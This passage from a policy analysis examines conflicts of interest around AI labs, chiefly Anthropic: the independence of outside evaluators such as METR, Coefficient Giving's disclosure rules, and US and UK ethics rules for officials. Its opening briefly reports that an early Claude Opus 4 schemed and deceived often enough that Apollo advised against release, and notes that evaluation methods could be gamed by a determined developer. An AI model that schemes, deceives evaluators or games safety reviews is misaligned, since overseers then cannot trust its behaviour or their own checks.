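Apollo also advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often, according to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, published in May 2025. Together with METR's reviews, this makes it hard to believe that evaluators simply say what Anthropic wants.

Critical findings do not rule out subtler bias, because evaluators choose their subjects. METR concentrates on whether humans could lose control of AI, which Anthropic also treats as a central danger. METR has not investigated, for instance, whether Anthropic uses its lobbying to weaken competitors. Bass could accept every critical finding about acceleration, since in his theory alarm about AI eventually benefits Anthropic. A report that Anthropic had exaggerated a danger would be harder for him to explain. METR's agreement that the July models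 posed little risk is a small piece of evidence against his theory.

The companies also decide which evaluators get access. Suppose evaluators could carry out ten investigations of a lab, five of which would embarrass it, and the lab refuses four of those five. Only one of the six investigations they complete would lead to a critical report, so their record would look mild even though they reported honestly every time. METR staff also acknowledged in 2025 that their method of reviewing a lab's claims would not work against a developer determined to game it.

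METR's report on OpenAI contains the best direct evidence of pressure. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said this concern had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. This pressure had nothing to do with donors who own shares in Anthropic, so replacing them would not remove it. A legal right of access would help more, because a lab could no longer punish a critical evaluator by shutting it out.

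Even with guaranteed access, evaluators would have to rely heavily on their own judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of "auditing" AI labs was premature. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against established rules, and another auditor can repeat the work. Until AI evaluators have comparable standards, two honest teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, so a lab that picks its own evaluator could choose the more lenient one.

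## How funders and nonprofits have disclosed and managed their conflicts

Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood, has an internal policy for handling its staff's conflicts of interest and publishes a summary of it.

### Coefficient Giving's policy

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers everyone who works there. It also requires grant investigators, who assess and recommend grants, to list relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grants. The list includes relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, mentees and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year, and Coefficient encourages them to add new conflicts as they arise.

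Coefficient's lawyers review the lists, consult the organization's leaders and recommend how to handle each conflict. Sometimes telling the people who approve the grant is enough. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the grant or the investigator withdraws from it. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, whether a suitable replacement is available, and how biased or unfair the decision might be or appear. When an investigation or renewal begins, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the agreed remedy.

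According to the public summary, no relationship automatically leads to recusal. An investigator could assess a grant to her husband's employer if the lawyers thought a second reviewer was enough. This flexibility is useful in a small field, but the investigators with the most friends among the grantees may also be the hardest to replace.

Coefficient discourages its staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees, because a director owes the organization loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests they attend board meetings as observers or give detailed feedback instead, though it allows board seats under certain conditions. Its chair, Cari Tuna, sits on the board of GiveWell, whose chief executive sits on Coefficient's. According to GiveWell, Coefficient and Good Ventures pay no more than 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses, which limits how much it depends on them.

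The rules on personal investments cover individual shares and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds. Staff may not trade on confidential information or trade shares in any company on a restricted list. Read literally, the restricted list would allow employees to keep shares they already owned in a listed company but stop them from selling, which would leave the conflict in place.

Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the policy had no section on board seats. It gave examples of conflicts that the current version omits, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Open Philanthropy's lawyers listed "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps, while Coefficient's lawyers now recommend measures. This may be only a change of wording, since the current version also mentions required steps.

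Coefficient does not publish the disclosures, the restricted list or any count of how often investigators withdraw, so outsiders can't tell whether the list includes Anthropic. The summary also contains no specific rule for the founders' holdings. Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists him as a board member. He and Tuna covered the organization's operating costs in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, so any lawyers asked to rule on the founders' shares would depend on the founders for their salaries.

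The policy also works better for ties to grantees than for ties to labs. Suppose an investigator is assessing a grant to a group that wants Congress to restrict Anthropic, where her best friend works. The friend has no connection to the group but could lose money if its campaign succeeds. The investigator ought to list the friendship, but she first has to recognize that it overlaps with her grants, which is much less obvious than if the friend were asking for the money.

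### Disclosure before and after 2017

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed its staff's relationships with grantees in its public descriptions of grants. It then generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Critics have reported this change, and Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* confirms it. Since the change, investigators have disclosed relevant relationships internally, and the people who approve grants consider them before deciding. Open Philanthropy said its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It reserved the right to publish a relationship when this would help others learn from its work.

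A tally posted on August 11 (riceissa, 2017) preserves some of the old system. Its 88 entries, including duplicates, cover grants on subjects such as farm animals, criminal justice and malaria. Holden Karnofsky had disclosed relationships connected with three grants totaling $33.3 million, including $30 million for OpenAI. Two future founders of Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, are also listed on the funder's side, Amodei for the OpenAI grant and one other, and Olah for a grant to an AI institute in Montreal. Open Philanthropy kept the OpenAI disclosure online, including its two sentences on Karnofsky's engagement and shared house.

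Open Philanthropy made the change more than three years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have been meant to hide ties to that company. But it meant that readers of a grant description would not normally learn about those ties once they developed. Internal disclosure can still protect the decision, because an approver who learns of a friendship can bring in another reviewer, though outsiders can't check that this happened.

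### Karnofsky's withdrawal from grantmaking

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the first time he gave up a position because of his marriage. He cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Some people in AI safety still regret losing the seat, which they consider one of their community's most valuable assets at the time.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking but that people were confused about this. He considered the confusion a particular problem given whom he had married. His departure therefore ended a perceived conflict more than an actual one. He remained on the funder's board for the time being.

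A reader replied that the conflict was more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to divest all her shares. He said the decision was hers, the shares had important voting rights, and selling them would make little difference because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran. He accepted that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and left readers to decide how to weigh it. He also said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would make the shares less valuable if it had any effect.

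In an earlier exchange, he had said that his wife's pledge to give away most of her Anthropic equity did not cover her OpenAI equity, and that he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict.

Karnofsky has been franker than most people in this dispute, but his last reason for keeping the shares is weaker than the one about voting rights. He would wish Anthropic well because his wife runs it, even if she owned none of it, but the shares also give the household a financial stake, and that part of the conflict can be removed. When he left Open Philanthropy, he gave up his staff role and any day-to-day power over grants, but the marriage, the shares and, for a while, the board seat remained. He joined Anthropic nine months later.

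### Muehlhauser's resignation from Anthropic's board

When Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024, the company said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He later explained that the seat conflicted with that work, which included policy advocacy. Jason Matheny had left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust five months earlier to avoid similar conflicts with RAND's policy work.

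After leaving Anthropic's board, Muehlhauser no longer owed the company a director's duty of loyalty or had a vote on how it was run. But he still led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, distributing money from a couple who owned Anthropic shares. Any friendships he had made on the board presumably lasted too.

Some people worried about AI thought he should have kept the board seat and left Open Philanthropy. They argued that Open Philanthropy could easily have found another grantmaker with similar beliefs, whereas seats on the board of a leading lab are rare. One of them saw no conflict, and thought it would reflect badly on Anthropic if its directors could not support strong regulation. Giving up the seat probably mattered less than they thought, because the trust was due to take control of it in July anyway.

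Coefficient's present rule on board seats would not clearly have prevented the problem. It concerns nonprofit boards, and Anthropic is a company.

### The transfer of the Moskovitz stake

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, so they could no longer profit personally from them. They still had an interest in the share price, however, and Moskovitz remained on Coefficient's board.

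How much else changed depends on whether the couple control the nonprofit. If they do, they still decide when to sell and what to fund, but they have given up much more if its board is independent of them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit in the story that Matrice Jacobine reproduced, and nobody has confirmed Bass's claim that it is Good Ventures.

Whether a nonprofit must disclose its investments also depends on its legal type. Coefficient Giving recommends grants that are paid by several kinds of organization, including Good Ventures (a private foundation), a public charity, a social welfare organization and donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts held at a larger charity. Of these, only Good Ventures has to list its investments publicly. A foundation that uses the calendar year had to file its 2025 return by mid-November 2026 at the latest, so its holdings should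 soon be public. Investments held by the other organizations could stay undisclosed indefinitely.

The couple may have innocent reasons for keeping the nonprofit's name secret, such as avoiding many requests for money. But until they name it, grantees can't find out whether their grants depend on Anthropic's share price.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill requiring outside audits. On July 19, 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose safety tools seemed well placed to provide data for such audits. Gray Swan had launched publicly that week.

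Gray Swan (2024) responded six days later that it took no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Hendrycks would still divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity because of the accusation. That figure can only be rough because the company was young and private.

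The accusation had some merit even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, since a law that made developers test their models more carefully could have increased demand for its tools. Divestment removed this conflict completely and was the most thorough financial remedy of the four cases, but it came only after a critic had publicized the stake. Fortune (2024) was still reporting the criticism in November, two months after the governor vetoed the bill.

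Hendrycks kept his unpaid role at Gray Swan and another at xAI, Elon Musk's frontier lab. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) lists him as a safety adviser to xAI, with a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity. In November 2026, his center organized the statement against Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. If he was still advising xAI by then, he had a perceived conflict that selling shares could not have removed.

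### What experiments show about disclosure

Karnofsky relied mainly on disclosure in his policy work, as do most think tanks with a donor who has a stake in their work. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire.

In one experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a series of jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received written advice from an adviser who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. In half of the pairs where the adviser had this conflict, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

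| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Difference | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by $4.00 more on average. The estimators became more suspicious, but they discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their estimates rose by $1.33. They also earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict, while their advisers earned more.

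The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply, and that others may have felt exaggeration was acceptable because the estimators had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The estimators knew that the advice was probably too high but not by how much, and it is hard to ignore a number after seeing it.

A legislator reading a policy paper from a group with ties to Anthropic is worse off than those estimators, who knew which way the advice was slanted. Critics disagree about whether such ties make safety groups too keen on regulation or too lenient with the labs, so a legislator who knows only that the tie exists can't tell whether to favor a stricter or milder law than the paper recommends.

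Later studies have qualified the result. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Karnofsky's practice of disclosing at the start of a meeting may therefore protect listeners less than a written disclosure they can think about later.

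Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to avoid a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, so disclosure may help mostly by discouraging people from taking on conflicts. Hendrycks's case is similar, since he gave up his stake after it became public. A conflict that came from a marriage would be much harder to avoid.

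Readers can also discount research too much because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its manufacturer had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. But they marked down rigorous industry-funded trials about as much as poor ones. By contrast, in a randomized trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found that showing peer reviewers the authors' conflicts made no clear difference to their ratings. Together, the studies suggest that even experts struggle to adjust for conflicts by the right amount.

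The coin experiment's results are also probably too pessimistic for AI policy. Its advisers were strangers who would never meet the estimators again, whereas a think tank that misleads Congress may lose its reputation, and rivals can check its reasoning. The results give little reason to keep conflicts secret, though they are a good argument against relying on disclosure alone.

### A stricter standard from medical research

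American medical researchers face much stricter rules. Under a regulation the US Public Health Service revised in 2011, universities and other institutions must manage the financial conflicts of researchers funded by the Service's agencies, the largest of which is the National Institutes of Health.

| | Medical research rule | Coefficient Giving's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The researcher, spouse and dependent children | The investigator, plus relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and mentees |
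| Financial threshold | Any equity in a private company, or more than $5,000 in payments and listed shares | None stated |
| Updates | Every year, and within 30 days of a new interest | Every year, sooner if possible |
| Who decides on a remedy | An official at the institution | The legal team, with the leadership |
| What the public can learn | Senior researchers' names, the company, the type of interest and its approximate value | Nothing by default |
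| Penalty | The agency can suspend funding | Possible mark against the employee's performance |

The institution must post this information on a public website or provide it within five business days to anyone who asks. The requirement covers only interests the institution has judged to be conflicts with the funded research, so a researcher's unrelated shares stay private.

Coefficient's policy is better than the medical rule in one respect, which is that it covers friendships as well as money. The medical rule would not have required Karnofsky to report that he shared a house with Dario Amodei. But it would have required him to report his wife Daniela Amodei's shares in a private company, whatever they were worth. If the institution had found a conflict, it would have had to publish the shares' approximate value or state that the value could not readily be determined. Karnofsky disclosed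 the shares voluntarily but did not give their value.

Neither the medical rule nor Coefficient's disclosure lists cover the largest holding, which is Moskovitz's. The medical rule applies to people who do the research and the lists apply to people who investigate grants, and he does neither. To close this gap, a funder would need a separate rule requiring its donors to name any organization that holds their lab shares, publish the shares' approximate value each year and stay out of decisions on grants that could affect the lab. Such a rule will matter more if Anthropic's founders and employees start giving through Coefficient, as Smith expects.

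Coefficient could object that the medical rule exists because taxpayers pay for the research, while it spends private money. It could also repeat its concern about privacy. That concern is reasonable for friendships and romances, since the other person may not have agreed to appear in a public database, but it is much weaker for shares and former jobs. Coefficient could publish shares and former jobs with each grant and keep personal relationships internal, which would restore part of what it removed in 2017.

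## How the American and British governments have handled officials with company ties

An American government official who mishandles a conflict of interest risks prison, while Coefficient Giving's staff risk only a mark against their performance. British officials mostly work under conditions they have agreed with a senior civil servant. Both governments have applied their rules to people with ties to AI companies, with results ranging from a forced sale of shares to removal from a job within days.

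### What American law forbids

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part personally and substantially, including by giving advice, in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organization where the official works or sits on the board, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

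A particular matter can be a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a policy that affects the whole economy. For example, an official who owns Anthropic shares would be barred from helping to write testing rules for frontier labs, but she could probably work on a general cut in corporate taxes.

If Holden Karnofsky had taken a government job in AI policy, the ban would have treated the Anthropic shares of his wife, Daniela Amodei, as his own. Disclosing the marriage at the start of a meeting would not have satisfied it. The ban would not have covered her brother Dario's shares, because it does not extend to in-laws or friends.

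The official responsible for an employee's appointment can waive the ban in advance and in writing if the employee fully discloses the interest and it seems too small to affect their work. The test is easier for temporary employees on federal advisory committees. The government's need for them only has to outweigh the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it.

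### Selling shares and leaving an old employer

Officials can avoid most of these problems by selling their shares, and they can often postpone the tax on the gain. To do so, they need a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the rules, before the sale, and they must move the money into government bonds or a diversified fund. Suppose an official bought shares for $500,000 and sells them for $1.5 million. At a tax rate of 20 percent, she would normally owe $200,000 on the gain. With a certificate, she owes nothing until she sells the replacement investment.

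This relief helps investors more than lab employees, because it covers only capital gains. In one example from the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an employee got his shares by exercising options in a company benefit plan. His gain counts as ordinary income, so he can't get a certificate. A researcher who received much of her pay in options could therefore owe the full tax in the year she joined the government.

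Even without shares, an official may feel loyal to former colleagues. Under a separate regulation, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), officials must stay out of a matter in which a former employer is a party for one year after leaving it, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. A related rule on CustomsMobile sets the period at two years if the former employer made them certain special payments. The agency can let an official take part if the government's need outweighs the doubts. In deciding, it may consider how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, but not the official's reputation for honesty.

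The one-year rule applies only to matters with specific parties. One of the regulation's examples is a Labor Department employee whose spouse works for a large corporation. The employee may help draft a safety law that would cost the corporation money, because the law would apply to every employer with at least five workers. By the same reasoning, a former Anthropic researcher with no shares could help write general standards for AI testing on her first day in government, but would normally have to wait a year before testing Claude.

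The regulation also deals with friendship, but less strictly. In another of its examples, a Defense Department employee is testing a jet engine made by a division that his lifelong best friend runs. Friends are not on the list of covered relationships, but the employee could reasonably conclude that he should stop working on the engine.

### Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021, had once lived with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, and had served as one of Anthropic's trustees until that spring. In March, VentureBeat had reported that some employees of NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

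His job at OpenAI ended too long ago for the one-year rule to apply, but his trusteeship was recent, and the rule covers trustees as well as employees. A reasonable person would hardly distinguish the trust from Anthropic, since it exists to choose Anthropic's directors, though a lawyer might object that the two are legally separate.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with both companies to test their models. Christiano would normally have had to stay out of work on Anthropic's models until the spring of 2025, unless NIST authorized him. NIST would have had a good argument for doing so, because few people in government knew how to test such models. His friendship with Anthropic's chief executive was a separate reason for caution that would not have expired after a year.

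### Academics on loan to the government

Section 209 of the same title generally bars anyone except the government from paying executive branch employees for their government work. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities, local governments and some nonprofits to lend staff to federal agencies.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the rules for lending staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Staff must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. The agency can cover all, part or none of the cost, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*. If the agency pays nothing, the lender and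 its donors cover the full cost of the official's government work.

People on loan to federal agencies count as federal employees under section 208, so its criminal ban applies to them. The four agencies that GAO studied checked candidates for conflicts of interest. But the federal personnel office lacked complete records of the loans, so it could not say how often agencies used them. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out how many of the government's AI advisers came on loan.

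Jason Matheny used the Act to bring Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House. Matheny had founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Buchanan worked, and held several White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed it each month, so Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, was not paying for his government work. His case therefore supports Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about outside funding less than a donor-funded fellowship would.

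Section 208 covers the financial interests of an official's employer, but not those of the employer's donors. Buchanan was still a Georgetown employee, so the statute would have barred him from deciding on a federal grant to the university. It would not have barred him from working on chip exports just because an investor in Anthropic had funded his research center.

Matheny had recently left Georgetown, which would be a party to any agreement to borrow its staff. If he helped arrange the loan within a year of leaving, he would probably have needed authorization. The newspaper did not report that either man had broken a rule.

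### Fellows in Congress

Section 208 and the one-year rule do not apply to people who work in Congress, so a fellow paid by a donor has to follow only Senate or House rules.

Senate offices must report who pays an outside-funded fellow and how much. They must do so when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) also requires full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days to sign an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. But in 2021 only fellows who earned at least $132,552 had to file a financial disclosure report, so a fellow who earned less could own shares in an AI lab without listing them.

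The Senate also bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them. The House has a similar ban but did not require reports on who was paying, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group whose staff member criticized Horizon's fellowships in Politico. POGO compared the Senate's files with a directory of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science and found that only 30 percent of the 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms on file. Compliance may have improved since then.

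Even a complete form may reveal little, because fellows do not have to report who funds their fellowship program. POGO found four fellows who correctly named the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies as the source of their pay. The institute's sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow could likewise name Horizon and leave out Open Philanthropy, and a reader of the form would have no reason to think of Dustin Moskovitz or Anthropic.

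It is also unclear how the Senate's ban applies to such a fellow. Horizon sells nothing and belongs to no obvious industry, so a narrow reading would allow its fellows to work on any AI bill. If the ban also covered the policy interests of Horizon's donors, it would rule out most of the work these fellows were hired to do. POGO, which also sponsors fellows, has a stricter policy that Horizon could copy. Its fellows promise not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. While they are in Congress, POGO discusses only employment matters with them. It also publishes their stipends.

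### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, had a much larger financial conflict than any fellow is likely to have. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He could do both as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days in any 365. Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked in a letter whether he had exceeded that limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached it on July 25, 2025. Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay below it.

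The White House gave Sacks two waivers, one for crypto in March 2025 and one for AI in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025). Warren described the first waiver in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million that he personally owned. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies came to less than 3.8 percent of his investments, and the White House concluded that his crypto holdings were too small to affect his work.

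Judging a holding by its share of a person's wealth favors very rich officials. For someone with $1 billion in investments, a holding that makes up 3.8 percent of the total is worth $38 million, and a policy that raised its value by a fifth would earn that person $7.6 million.

Sacks was also disposing of his holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies, according to a June 2025 White House memo reported by Axios (2025). But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at great cost to himself, and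 that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers.

That approval is hard to assess. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* reports. Warren wrote in May 2025 that it was unclear whether the office had supported the waiver or merely been consulted.

Sacks's first waiver, which covered crypto, had some precedent. A list from the Biden White House (2023) includes a waiver for Andy Slavitt, who worked on the response to COVID-19. It let him work on matters that might affect three related investment companies, but not on matters in which those companies were parties. Sacks's waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", a legal category that also excludes cases with specific parties. The main difference was that Sacks's waiver was broader, covering an entire industry.

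Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, reports in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Temporary employees on such councils can seek waivers under the easier test. In May, Trump postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks passed on companies' concerns, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (2026). Leaving the adviser's job ended the conflict of interest in that role, but Sacks kept some of his influence.

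### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. He lost the job within days, even though he had reportedly given up his Anthropic shares.

Accounts of his removal differ:

- The Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction and had selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Burns was still in the onboarding process at the time, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The article had originally said that he would leave CAISI, which suggests that he had already started.
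- The Washington Post reported that the White House asked Burns to resign as director after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.
- Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) that Burns was ousted four days into his tenure. Khanna said many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, and asked the department for its reasons.

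The disagreement about whether Burns had started may be mostly a matter of wording, since a new director can spend his first four days on paperwork. The disagreement about the reason is more serious. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and the defense secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But it is odd that the White House would learn so late about a job that Burns's résumé presumably listed.

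The conflict rules did not require his removal. If he had no shares left, section 208 would not have barred him from work affecting Anthropic. He would normally have had to stay out of CAISI's dealings with Anthropic for a year, but a deputy could have handled those. If the Post is right, the administration removed him because it was fighting his former employer, not to manage a conflict of interest. Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

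### Ian Hogarth's fixed price

In June 2023 the British government chose an investor in Anthropic to lead the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. Under a code of conduct, board members of public bodies must declare any interests, including those of close family, that could conflict or seem to conflict with their duties. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, then agrees conditions with them.

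The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) sets out the conditions for Hogarth, a technology investor. He sold his shares in three AI companies within the taskforce's scope, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and his stake in Faculty, which was outside it. He kept his shares in Stability AI, which was also within the scope, but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. The shares he sold were priced as of June 2023, when he took office, even if they had risen in value by the time of the sale.

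To see why the date matters, suppose a new official owns 10,000 shares worth £20 each on her first day and takes nine months to find a buyer.

| Market price when she sells | Ordinary sale | Price fixed on her first day | Price capped at the first-day level |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £500,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £20 | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| £10 | £100,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 |

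In an ordinary sale, the official would gain £300,000 if the price rose to £50 during those nine months, so she would have a reason to favor policies that helped the company. With a fixed price, the buyer gets that gain, and her actions in office don't change what she receives.

A cap removes the gain but not the risk of loss, so an official with capped shares would still lose £100,000 if a harsh new rule halved the price before she sold. A fixed price is better in principle, but it would be hard to find a buyer willing to pay £20 for a share worth £10. The department used a cap when Matt Clifford, another investor, became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025 and agreed to sell his stake in Faculty.

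The starting price can also be uncertain. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), if Faculty had no valuation from the previous 12 months, Clifford and the company could set the price themselves after discussing it with the department.

Hogarth probably gave up a lot of money, since Anthropic was worth only a few billion dollars in mid-2023. He remained a partner in the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies directly within the institute's scope. The government published these terms, but not the value of his shares or the names of the buyers.

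### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Clifford had helped set up the taskforce that Hogarth led. As the prime minister's adviser, he agreed to make no new AI investments and to stay out of public purchasing decisions. He could keep most of the AI shares he already had but could not buy or sell any without permission. The restriction on trading prevented him from using what he learned in government to buy or sell shares, but he still stood to gain if AI companies did well.

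Matt Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, from 2022. At the start of September 2026, he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA post. The department responsible for ARIA had reviewed and approved the plan, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford would stay out of any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. ARIA was an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic said Clifford had no part in their commercial discussions.

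On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that Clifford's keeping his posts at both ARIA and Anthropic created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA the following Monday, five days after joining Anthropic. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

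Nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly, but recusal was poorly suited to his situation. Onwurah wrote that much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so Clifford might have had to recuse himself often. A chair also learns about research plans that would interest an AI company, and he would still know about them while working at his other job.

After Clifford resigned, the government asked him to stay until November 6 while it looked for a successor, so he held both jobs for about two months, with safeguards. Onwurah welcomed his resignation but still wanted to see the assessments. She had asked the minister to reply to her letter by September 18 and said she intended to publish the reply.

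### Rishi Sunak's published conditions

Former ministers can have conflicts too, because a company may hire them for their contacts or their knowledge of government plans. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025. He first had to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which reviewed such jobs and published its conditions in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

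For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government or start contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, or advise the company on government contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, but not on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister. He also had to keep privileged government information confidential indefinitely. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

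The committee saw little risk that the job was a reward for past favors. Sunak had met Anthropic only as part of a group, and the government knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee worried more that he would seem to offer Anthropic unfair access to ministers.

The two-year limits ran from Sunak's last day in office, in July 2024. The committee gave its advice 14 months later, so the limits restricted his work for Anthropic for only about ten months, until July 2026. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, though the code of conduct for ministers required them to follow it.

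### What each remedy costs

| Official | Tie | Remedy | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | His research center's main funder was Open Philanthropy | Loan from Georgetown, with the government repaying his salary | Documents released later under a public records law | Helped design chip export controls |
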